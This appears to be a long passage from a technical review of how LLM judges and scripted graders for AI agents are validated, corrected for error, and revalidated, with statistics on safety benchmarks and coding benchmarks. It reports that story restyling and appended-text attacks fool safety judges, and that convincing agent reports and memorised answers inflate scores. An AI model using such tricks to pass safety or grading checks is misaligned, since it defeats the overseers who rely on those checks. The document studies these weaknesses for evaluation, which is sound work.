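A list still makes verdicts more consistent and discourages trivial flags. The judge could use the list and then answer a separate question about any other harm, and a person could review those extra flags. For tasks without a list, Wu and colleagues already use a more general instruction asking whether the agent acted safely and within the task. Running the judge with each instruction on the same trajectories would show how many verdicts depend on the list.

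### Validations against human labels

Chen and colleagues checked DeepSeek-R1, the judge for LPS-Bench, on 216 runs, 72 from each of three agents. They chose runs across nine types of risk, without regard to the judge's verdicts. Two annotators independently labelled each run "safe", "unsafe" or "execution failed" without seeing those verdicts. The annotators agreed on 210 runs, and the judge gave the same label on 202 of these (96.2%).

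This is a good result, but a judge could score well just by knowing which agent produced each run. In the benchmark's main results, the judge labelled about 79% of the Claude agent's runs safe, compared with 15% of the DeepSeek agent's and 6% of the Qwen agent's. A program that labelled every Claude run "safe" and every other run "unsafe" would match about 86% of those verdicts without reading any of the runs.

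How much the judge's eight errors matter also depends on their direction. At these rates, about two-thirds of the audited runs were unsafe. The judge therefore missed about 6% of the unsafe runs if all eight errors were misses, or wrongly flagged about 11% of the safe runs if all eight were false alarms.

The annotators and the judge worked from a written criterion for each case. For a task to book theatre tickets, for example, the criterion listed the unclear details the agent had to ask about before booking. Such criteria make agreement easier, but the audit can't show whether they cover every harm.

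Jia and colleagues found much lower agreement in their validation. Two annotators labelled each of 160 runs, which had up to four turns and covered 16 types of risk. The annotators agreed on 128 runs (80%), and the judge, GPT-5.4, matched their label on 109 of those (85.2%).

Each annotator spent two hours on the work, or a minute and a half per run if the two pairs of annotators shared the runs equally, compared with 47 minutes for OSReward. The runs were short, but hurried labelling may explain some of the disagreement. The judge agreed with individual annotators 78.1% of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

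The direction of the judge's errors matters here too, because the benchmark's main result is an average unsafe rate of 47.1% across 12 agents. The judge differed from the agreed human label on 15% of runs. If most of those errors went the same way, the true rate could be more than ten percentage points higher or lower, while errors in both directions would largely cancel out.

GPT-5.4 also helped write the scenarios and played the user who put pressure on the agent. Three other judge models gave mostly similar verdicts, with agreement generally above 85%. That is higher than the agreement between people, but the models may make the same mistakes.

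Caldwell and colleagues validated their judge twice. In the first sample of 100 runs, it flagged all 74 that a majority of the five annotators considered violations. It cleared only 17 of the other 26, a specificity of 65.4%. One or two annotators had also marked eight of the nine runs it wrongly flagged. The judge had to cite specific actions, and in 70 of the 74 violating runs it cited at least one that three or more annotators had marked, so it usually flagged these runs for the right reason.

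For the second sample, an expert labelled 50 runs that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had cleared, without seeing its verdicts. The script had failed to prove a violation in any of these runs. The expert found violations in 36 of the flagged runs and none of the cleared ones, so the judge's recall was 100% and its precision 72%. Re-weighting the sample to match the share of runs the judge flagged, among all those where the script proved no violation, raises the judge's estimated specificity from 78% to 90.5%.

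The recall figure is less certain than "36 out of 36" suggests. The judge cleared 882 runs, and the sample cannot rule out that 6% of them were violations. In that case, the judge would have missed about 53 violations, and its recall would be about 82%.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

The ScopeBench judge alone has four different accuracies, depending on which runs count and how much weight each one gets:

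| Runs counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First sample, only the 68 runs on which all five annotators agreed | 99% |
| First sample, all 100 runs, majority label | 91% |
| Second sample, as drawn | 86% |
| Second sample, re-weighted | 92% |

The accuracy figures of 96.2% for LPS-Bench and 85.2% for ForesightSafety-SAGE both exclude runs on which annotators disagreed. This makes little difference for LPS-Bench, where accuracy would be 93.5% if the judge were wrong on all six contested runs and 96.3% if it were right on all of them. For ForesightSafety-SAGE, where annotators disagreed on a fifth of the runs, the same calculation gives a range of 68% to 88%.

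Even with the same counting rule, the samples would differ in their share of unsafe runs, how difficult the cases are and how carefully they were labelled. The policies also differ. Someone choosing between judges has to test them on the same runs, under the policy the judges will apply in use.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges on the same set of single replies, in Chinese, to disguised harmful requests. No judge had both the highest recall and the fewest false alarms. Some disguises lowered the recall of all seven.

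Their policy counts a faithful translation of harmful text as unsafe. A judge built for a different policy might reasonably label the translation safe and would then be marked wrong. The reference labels came mainly from several models, with experts checking samples, so judges that resemble those models may have had an advantage.

### Rewording the policy

If a safety verdict depends on a written policy, it should depend on what the policy means and not on how someone happened to phrase it. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, test this by keeping the trajectory fixed and changing the policy. They propose three principles:

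1. Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning should not change the verdict.
2. Making the policy more lenient should change verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe", and hardly ever the other way.
3. Verdicts that do change should mostly concern ambiguous runs, on which people might also disagree.

For the first principle, a model rewrote the policy by restructuring sentences, replacing words with synonyms of equal force, or moving exceptions into a section at the front. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including its scope, exceptions and burden of proof. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found no difference on any point.

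Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the input is identical. The researchers therefore ran each original prompt three times and measured how often pairs of verdicts differed. They subtracted this noise from the share of verdicts that changed after a rewrite:

excess flips = flips after a rewrite − flips between identical runs

The correction matters a lot for GPT-5.4 mini, because without it noise would have looked like sensitivity to wording. The model's verdicts changed in 7% to 9% of cases after a rewrite, depending on the type of rewrite, but they also changed in 6.8% of comparisons between identical runs.

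| Judge | Noise | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, moved exceptions | Flips from strict to lenient policy | Share of flips on clear runs after equivalent rewrites | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 18% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 31% | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% | 31% | 0.47 |
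| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% | 43% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% | 29% | 0.03 to 0.41 |

Across the five judges, more than 500 verdicts changed under the more lenient policy, all but one in the expected direction. The lenient policy changed at least 32% of verdicts, while no type of equivalent rewrite changed more than 10.4% beyond the noise. These numbers do not support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones.

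The smaller effect is still a problem when comparing agents whose safety rates differ by a few points. It also persists when only clear runs are counted. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, moving the exceptions had the largest effect of the three equivalent rewrites.

The score in the last column combines the three principles:

score = 1 − 5 × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U], with a minimum of 0

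Here E is the rate of excess flips, with negative values set to zero, and D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips in the expected direction. U is the share of flips that occurred on clear runs after an equivalent rewrite. For GPT-5.4 mini, the formula gives 1 − 5 × (0.0044 + 0.0024 + 0.054), or about 0.70.

The range from 0.70 to 0.03 exaggerates the differences between judges. Weng and colleagues chose the multiplier of 5 so that the lowest score would be about 0.03. That score also counts every unreadable output from Gemini 3 Flash after a rewrite as a changed verdict. Including only readable outputs gives 0.41. Unreadable outputs are a defect, but a stricter output format might fix them without making the judge less sensitive to wording.

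The scores also depend heavily on U, which is hard to interpret. Three of the five types of rewrite in the main test were equivalent, and half of the runs used to calculate U were clear. If flips were random and spread evenly over runs and rewrites, about 30% would therefore fall on clear runs after an equivalent rewrite. GPT-5.6 Sol's 31% is close to that level, yet it accounts for the judge's entire loss of 0.46 points. The excess flip rates are better evidence, and they show no sensitivity to equivalent wording in this judge.

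A judge's verdicts can also be stable but wrong. In one example, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, but the judge labelled the run "unsafe" in every repetition. The judge switched to the correct verdict, "safe", when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception.

The judges ranked differently under a second policy. GPT-5.4 mini had the fewest excess flips of the four smaller judges under the original policy but the most under the new one. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the test with the policy they use. In practice, they could write a few equivalent versions of that policy, have people confirm that the versions mean the same thing, and run the judge several times with each.

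### Changes in style

A reply can also change in ways that should not affect the judge's verdict. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *KNOW THY JUDGE*, took 100 single replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. People relabelled the rewritten replies, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the original ones.

Four safety judges then graded both versions. Bullet points made little difference, but stories caused more misses in three of the four:

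| Judge | Harmful replies missed, original | Harmful replies missed, story | Harmless replies flagged, original | Harmless replies flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

HarmBench's judge missed 12 more replies out of 50, an increase of 24 percentage points that is unlikely to be chance. WildGuard missed only five more, too few to rule out chance. The three judges that missed more also raised fewer false alarms, so the story style seems to have made them more lenient overall.

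Eiras and colleagues also tried to fool the judges with attacks that added text to a reply but left its harmful content in place. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original replies, but under two of the three attacks it judged all 50 harmful replies safe. HarmBench's judge, which the story style had affected most, resisted the standard additions better, but much longer ones fooled it too. Testing a judge on ordinary style changes therefore does not show how well it resists deliberate attacks.

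### Changes in attack, model and topic

Judges face even more varied replies in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with harmful requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined four models' replies to requests on a range of harmful topics, under five attack methods. People rated 6,642 replies from 1 to 5, and replies rated as partial compliance or higher counted as harmful.

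The researchers then tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing and varied with the attack, the model and the topic. On replies to undisguised harmful requests, for example, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. Another judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on one model's replies, depending on the attack, so a different threshold would not have helped much.

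These results apply only to a difficult selection of replies. To save labelling time, the researchers had people label only the replies that a first judge had flagged. This removed the obvious refusals, which most judges handle easily, and kept the harmless replies that the first judge had wrongly flagged. A judge that correctly clears 900 obvious refusals and guesses on the remaining 100 replies would be 95% accurate on the full set but 50% accurate on the 100 difficult ones.

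The paper also appears to have swapped two percentages. It gives 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%. The counts are probably right, because the paper reports that higher ratings were progressively less common on its scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. If so, about four in five of the first judge's flags were false alarms, and the labelled set was far less balanced than the paper describes.

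These false alarms affect claims about jailbreaks. Researchers often count an attack as successful if a judge flags any of the replies it produces, and one method made up to 10,000 attempts per request. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would produce about ten false successes in 10,000 attempts, on average. In one comparison, this method had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

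*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives good evidence that many reported attack successes were false. However, nobody labelled the replies that the first judge cleared, so the study cannot show how many successful attacks that judge missed, and the correction accounts only for false successes.

Adding more judges did not solve the problem. For some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. These studies tested judges of single replies, and several of those judges are older than current models, so their error rates do not carry over to trajectory judges. An evaluator can still apply the studies' methods to trajectory judges by restyling an agent's final message or comparing a judge's accuracy across agents.

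### When a safety test finds nothing

A judge's misses matter most when a safety test finds no problem. Such a result is reassuring only if the test would probably have found a problem had one existed. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious problem, and the tests find nothing. That chance falls only to about 7% if the tests would miss such a problem 70% of the time, but to about 0.6% if they would miss it 5% of the time. These figures assume that the tests never raise a false alarm.

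Planted faults can help estimate the miss rate, though only for known kinds of misbehaviour.

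## Correcting reported rates for grader error

An imperfect grader usually produces a biased success rate, and grading more runs does not remove the bias. If you know the grader's sensitivity and specificity, you can estimate the true rate from the reported one. The correction takes only simple algebra, but it magnifies uncertainty, and error rates measured on one agent may not hold for another.

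### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A judge of task completion passes the successful runs that it recognises and the failed runs that it mistakes for successes. If θ is the true success rate, then

reported rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for θ gives

θ = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

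Suppose the WebVoyager judge and the Universal Verifier grade the same runs of an agent and report success rates of 60% and 33%, respectively. The error rates below come from the 140 in-house runs that Rosset and colleagues labelled.

| | WebVoyager judge (GPT-4o) | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Specificity | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Reported rate | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Reported rate + specificity − 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
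| Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Corrected rate | 48% | 48% |

The two reports look incompatible, but both imply that the agent succeeds about 48% of the time.

A judge's false positives and false negatives cancel out when an agent's true success rate is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). For the WebVoyager judge, this rate is 65%, so the judge overstates the success rate of any agent below 65% and understates it for any agent above. For the Universal Verifier, it is 3%, so the verifier understates the success rate of almost every agent.

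The same calculation explains a result in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers. A model judged whether pairs of review comments were similar, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Its false positives and false negatives cancel when about 20% of pairs are similar. Pairs of AI reviewers had a raw rate of around 20%, so the correction changed it by less than one point. Pairs that included a human had raw rates of only 5% to 8%, where the correction matters more; it reduces a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

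The formula's denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It also shows how much a judge shrinks differences between agents. With the WebVoyager judge, two agents 20 points apart would appear only about 6 points apart.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Dividing by J magnifies any error in the reported rate. A sampling error of one point becomes 3.2 points for the WebVoyager judge and 1.5 points for the Universal Verifier. Errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity add to this. Lee and colleagues combine all three sources:

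standard error = √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J

Here p is the reported rate on n judged runs, and Se and Sp are the grader's sensitivity and specificity. People labelled m₁ successful runs and m₀ failed ones. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the corrected rate. For small samples, the method adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each set of labelled runs, and about two passes and two fails to the judged runs. It also shifts the centre of the interval slightly.

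The reference set in the example has about 80 successful and 60 failed runs. These are the resulting intervals:

| Judged runs | WebVoyager judge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19% to 78% | 38% to 58% |
| Unlimited | 23% to 74% | 40% to 56% |

Grading more runs hardly reduces the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the labelled set. The WebVoyager judge's interval is so wide that its corrected rate is of little use.

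Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 judged and 200 labelled items. The method's intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. Ordinary intervals around the raw rate almost never contained it, except when the true rate was near the value at which the judge's errors cancel.

They also work out how to divide a fixed number of labels between failed and successful runs:

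m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)]

For the Universal Verifier this ratio is about 0.36, so 140 labels should cover about 37 failed runs and 103 successful ones. Successful runs need more labels because nearly all of the verifier's errors are on them. A pilot sample of ten runs of each kind provides the first estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The rule is an approximation for judges whose sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1.

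In practice the rule is hard to follow, because nobody knows whether a run succeeded until someone labels it. Choosing runs by the judge's verdict instead requires re-weighting.

The security-agent benchmark ScopeBench shows how much a corrected rate can depend on the estimated specificity. A script proved violations in 227 runs, and the judge flagged 331 of the other 1,213. With a sensitivity of 100% and the different estimates of the judge's specificity, correcting the rate in the 1,213 runs and adding the proven violations gives very different totals:

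| Specificity used | Corrected rate in the 1,213 runs | Total violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 65.4% (first sample) | 0% (the formula gives a negative number) | 15.8% |
| 78% (second sample, as drawn) | 6.8% | 21.5% |
| 90.5% (second sample, re-weighted) | 19.7% | 32.3% |
| No correction | 27.3% | 38.8% |

The re-weighted figure is the most credible. Caldwell and colleagues present the uncorrected total and the proven violations as their main results and use the correction only as a sensitivity analysis, which is sensible because the specificity estimate is based on so few labels.

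### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen formula uses labelled runs only to estimate the judge's error rates. But if people label a random sample of the agent's own runs, those labels also show directly how often the agent succeeds. Prediction-powered inference uses this information:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all runs + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on labelled runs

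Suppose a judge passes 60% of 1,000 runs. People label another 100 runs chosen at random and pass 47 of them, while the judge passes 58 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate on those 100 runs is 11 points higher than the people's, so the corrected estimate of the pass rate is 60 − 11 = 49%.

This method gives a poor judge too much influence. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ:

estimate = human pass rate on labelled runs + λ × (judge's pass rate on other runs − judge's pass rate on labelled runs)

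Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with the labels. For a judge as weak as WebVoyager's, the best λ is about 0.3, so the estimate in the example becomes 47 + 0.3 × (60 − 58), or 47.6%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, in large samples, even the original method is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. Their variance formulas give the following 95% margins for an agent with a true success rate of 48%, 140 randomly chosen labels and unlimited judged runs:

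| Method | WebVoyager judge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±8.3 points | ±8.3 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±24.8 points | ±8.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±9.6 points | ±6.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±7.9 points | ±5.8 points |

For the WebVoyager judge, the Rogan-Gladen margin is three times as wide as the margin from ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally good at recognising successes and failures has to be right at least 85% of the time before their correction can beat human labels alone. At 85%, it does so only for agents with a success rate near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, was good enough.

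Chen, Lu and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes, treating 10% of them as labelled. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. PPI++ was no better than using the human labels alone, because the judges were too weak to add much information. A simple interval based on only the 41 to 49 labelled votes would be about 24 to 26 points wide.

### How many labels a judge can save

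With the best λ and unlimited judged runs, PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the example, the reduction is about 51% for the Universal Verifier and 10% for the WebVoyager judge.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

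A simple case shows where the half comes from. Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also right with probability a, whether the answer is correct or not. Then

ρ² = (2a − 1)² / (2 × [a² + (1 − a)²])

Using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by 14% at a = 0.7 and by 39% at a = 0.9. The saving approaches 50% as a approaches 1, but never reaches it. Dorner and colleagues found that savings in practice were smaller than the theoretical limit.

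The limit matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge. It does not apply when checking a result is easier than producing it. For example, a judge that can look up a booking in a database may be far more accurate than the agent that had to make it, so it could save more than half of the labels.

Judges save less labelling when comparing two versions of an agent. Both versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only the remaining tasks help distinguish them. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested this on web runs that Lù and colleagues had labelled. With a judge, each label was on average as informative as 1.64 labels without one for estimating a single success rate, but only 1.30 for estimating the difference between two agents. For coding tasks, if people or tests check both versions on 80 tasks, adding the judge narrows the interval by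 only 5%.

### Using one set of labels for several agents

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every agent, an evaluator using Rogan-Gladen can measure them once and reuse them, even for agents that succeed much more or less often. This is an important advantage over prediction-powered inference.

Suppose people label runs from an agent that succeeds 57% of the time, and the Universal Verifier passes 39% of them, an average difference of 18 points. A new agent succeeds 20% of the time, and the verifier passes 14.4% of its runs. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.144 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.67, which is the correct 20%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels gives 14.4 + 18, or about 32%. This is too high because the new agent has fewer successes for the verifier to miss, so the average difference is smaller than 18 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler,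 2026) showed that adjusting λ so that PPI++ can reuse labels from another model turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen formula.

A judge's error rates often differ between agents, and correcting every agent's reported rate with the same error rates can then reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 10% of successful runs for both agent A and agent B, but wrongly passes 10% of A's failed runs and 30% of B's, perhaps because B writes more convincing reports.

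| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 45% |
| Successes passed | 45 of 50 | 40.5 of 45 |
| Failures passed | 5 of 50 | 16.5 of 55 |
| Reported rate | 50% | 57% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 50% | 59% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 50% | 45% |

The raw scores put B ahead by 7 points, although it is really 5 points behind. Correcting both scores with A's error rates increases B's false lead to 9 points. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the general formula for this bias:

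bias = [θ × (own sensitivity − borrowed sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × (borrowed specificity − own specificity)] / borrowed J

For agent B this is 0.55 × (0.9 − 0.7) / 0.8, or about 14 points. Because the formula divides by J, any mismatch has a larger effect when the judge is weak.

Li tested how much this matters using 35 coding agents that attempted the same 250 software repair tasks. Three judges read each proposed repair, and the software's own tests supplied the reference verdicts. The judges were more likely to pass a failed repair if it came from a stronger agent, even on the same task. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, passed between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed repairs, depending on the agent.

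Li then compared 20 pairs of successive versions. The difference between two versions' raw judge scores was off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised this error to 19.5 points. Some of the increase comes from dividing noisy estimates by a small J. On the labelled web runs, the same kind of correction raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. Li ruled out noise as the whole explanation for that increase, because simulated judges without agent-specific errors never produced so large a relative increase.

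Grader error can do more damage when the judge is close to guessing. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two models' reasoning on biology exam questions. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's reasoning but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was actually the more accurate model, by 4.8 points.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
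| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only PPI++ ranked the better model higher, and even its interval missed the true difference. PPI++ gave nearly the same estimate with a second judge, so the error probably came from the labelled questions that both analyses shared.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing labels between them. A clear difference in J is a reason not to share, but sharing can mislead even when no clear difference is found. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero.

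A judge's error rate can differ between agents even if the agents' identities are hidden from it. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the labelled web runs, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but these judges would still give an agent that takes more steps a lower score than an equally successful agent that takes fewer.

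Ameur and colleagues also built a partly simulated benchmark with four agents whose runs differed in ways that affected the judge. When they corrected every agent's results with the same error rates, the ranking was wrong in all 250 repetitions, and one agent's success rate was off by 24.5 points on average. The simulation shows how badly a shared correction can fail, but not how often it fails in practice.

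Their remedy is to have people check a random sample of each agent's runs, where each run has a known chance of being checked. The estimate starts with a predicted chance of success for every run, based on features such as its length and the judge's verdict. Each human label then corrects the prediction for that run, and the correction is weighted by the inverse of the run's chance of being checked. If people check half of the flagged runs and 5% of the cleared ones, each correction counts twice for a flagged run and 20 times for a cleared one. In the simulation, this method kept every agent's average error below 0.3 points. It works even when the predictions are poor, because the random checks remove the predictions' bias.

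Evaluators who watch the results of such an audit as they arrive may stop when an interval looks decisive, but an ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for this. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated the interval after every run. It contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

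### What correction cannot do

Correcting a rate does not change the individual verdicts. In the first example, raising the Universal Verifier's 33% to 48% implies that it wrongly failed about 15 of every 100 runs, but the formula does not identify which of the 67 failed runs those are. A developer choosing runs for training, or deciding whether to accept a particular result, still has only the judge's original verdict.

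Correction also can't recover information missing from a judge's verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the reported rate is the same whatever the true rate, and the formula divides by zero. Llama 3.1, which flagged almost every run in Mohammadi's support-desk test, has a J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of about −0.01, so an error of one percentage point in the share of runs it flags would move the corrected rate by about 100 points.

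Even a judge that once had adequate error rates can miss every defect in a new batch of runs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored customer transactions and found no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. When the reported rate is zero, the correction formula gives zero or a negative number for any judge that does better than chance, so no earlier estimate of the judge's sensitivity could have revealed those defects. The team found them only because people had also read cases that the judge had cleared.

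## Revalidating a grader and reporting its accuracy

A grader's measured error rates apply to the agents, tasks and definition of success in the test that produced them. If any of these changes, or a provider updates the model inside a judge, the old figures may no longer hold. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the validation and report it in enough detail for readers to tell whether it covers their case.

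### Why WebVoyager's agreement fell

In 2024, the WebVoyager judge agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks, with a kappa of 0.70. People agreed with each other about as well. In 2026, Rosset and colleagues measured the same judge's kappa as 0.31 on their in-house runs and 0.13 on the Browserbase runs. Several conditions had changed at once between the two studies, but the published figures give some idea of their effects.

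Kappa depends on the success rate as well as the grader's error rates, which explains part of its fall on the Browserbase runs. Only about 17% of those runs succeeded, while the 2024 figures imply a success rate of roughly half. At a success rate of 50%, the same error rates would give a kappa of 0.28 instead of 0.13. The success rate does not explain the in-house result, because 57% of those runs succeeded.

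A stricter definition of success could have a larger effect. An expert applying Rosset and colleagues' rules rejected 8 of 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' annotators had passed. If the same share of the successes from 2024 were relabeled as failures, and the judge had passed every relabeled run, its kappa would fall from 0.70 to about 0.44 without any change in its verdicts.

A grader's error rate also depends on the agent it grades. Among the WebVoyager runs that the Universal Verifier failed, the judge passed 60% of those by Fara-7B and 72% of those by a GPT-5 agent. The tasks and both graders were the same, so the difference probably comes from the agents' runs.

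Kappa also depends on the model inside the judge, and was higher on both sets with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-4o. The Browserbase labels may have favoured the Universal Verifier, because the annotators had seen its verdicts.

To measure each effect separately, a team would need to change one condition at a time. It could run today's judge on the 2024 runs, then relabel those runs under the new definition, and then add runs from a new agent. This is possible only if someone has kept the old trajectories.

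### From SWE-bench to SWE-Bench Pro

Scripted checkers also need revalidating. SWE-bench tasks come from problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the report and the code and has to write a fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. The projects' developers wrote these tests for their own fixes, so the tests may require details that aren't in the report.

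OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a screening of 1,699 of these tasks, in which three developers from a group of 93 rated each task. OpenAI removed the 68.3% of tasks in which at least one of the three found a serious problem. In one removed task, the tests required a warning message word for word, although the project's developers had settled on the wording in a discussion the agent could not see.

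OpenAI kept 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on this set, up from 16% on the original benchmark. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later described the new benchmark's error rate as relatively low.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported many remaining faults. OpenAI had selected 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

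| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check features missing from the description | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description does not mention, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model kept failing, so it is not an error rate for the whole benchmark.

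OpenAI's other concern was that some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some tasks or their reference fixes. This knowledge is especially useful when a test is unfair. For example, one task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. A test like this can pass a model that has memorized the answer and fail an equally capable model that has not.

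OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also adopted SWE-Bench Pro for its public dashboard (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

The new benchmark had similar problems. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined 100 random tasks and found that the most common fault was overly lenient tests. One task asked for a way to register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one.

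In May 2026, the company Datacurve compared the tests in SWE-Bench Pro with those in DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations on them three times, and had a language model judge the results. SWE-Bench Pro's tests had a wrong-acceptance rate of 8.5% and a wrong-rejection rate of 24%, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's. If these are shares of all runs, as seems likely, SWE-Bench Pro's tests gave the wrong verdict on about a third of runs.

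The reference verdicts in this comparison came from another automated grader, so they may contain errors too. DeepSWE also has faults that the comparison did not reveal. The *Veritas* audit found lenient checkers, and *Auditing DeepSWE* reports that 4 of the 113 reference solutions failed their own tests.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro on July 8, 2026, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this decision. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

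The true share could be higher, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared. The engineers also chose lenient tests as the main fault more often than the agents did, in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks compared with 4.1%.

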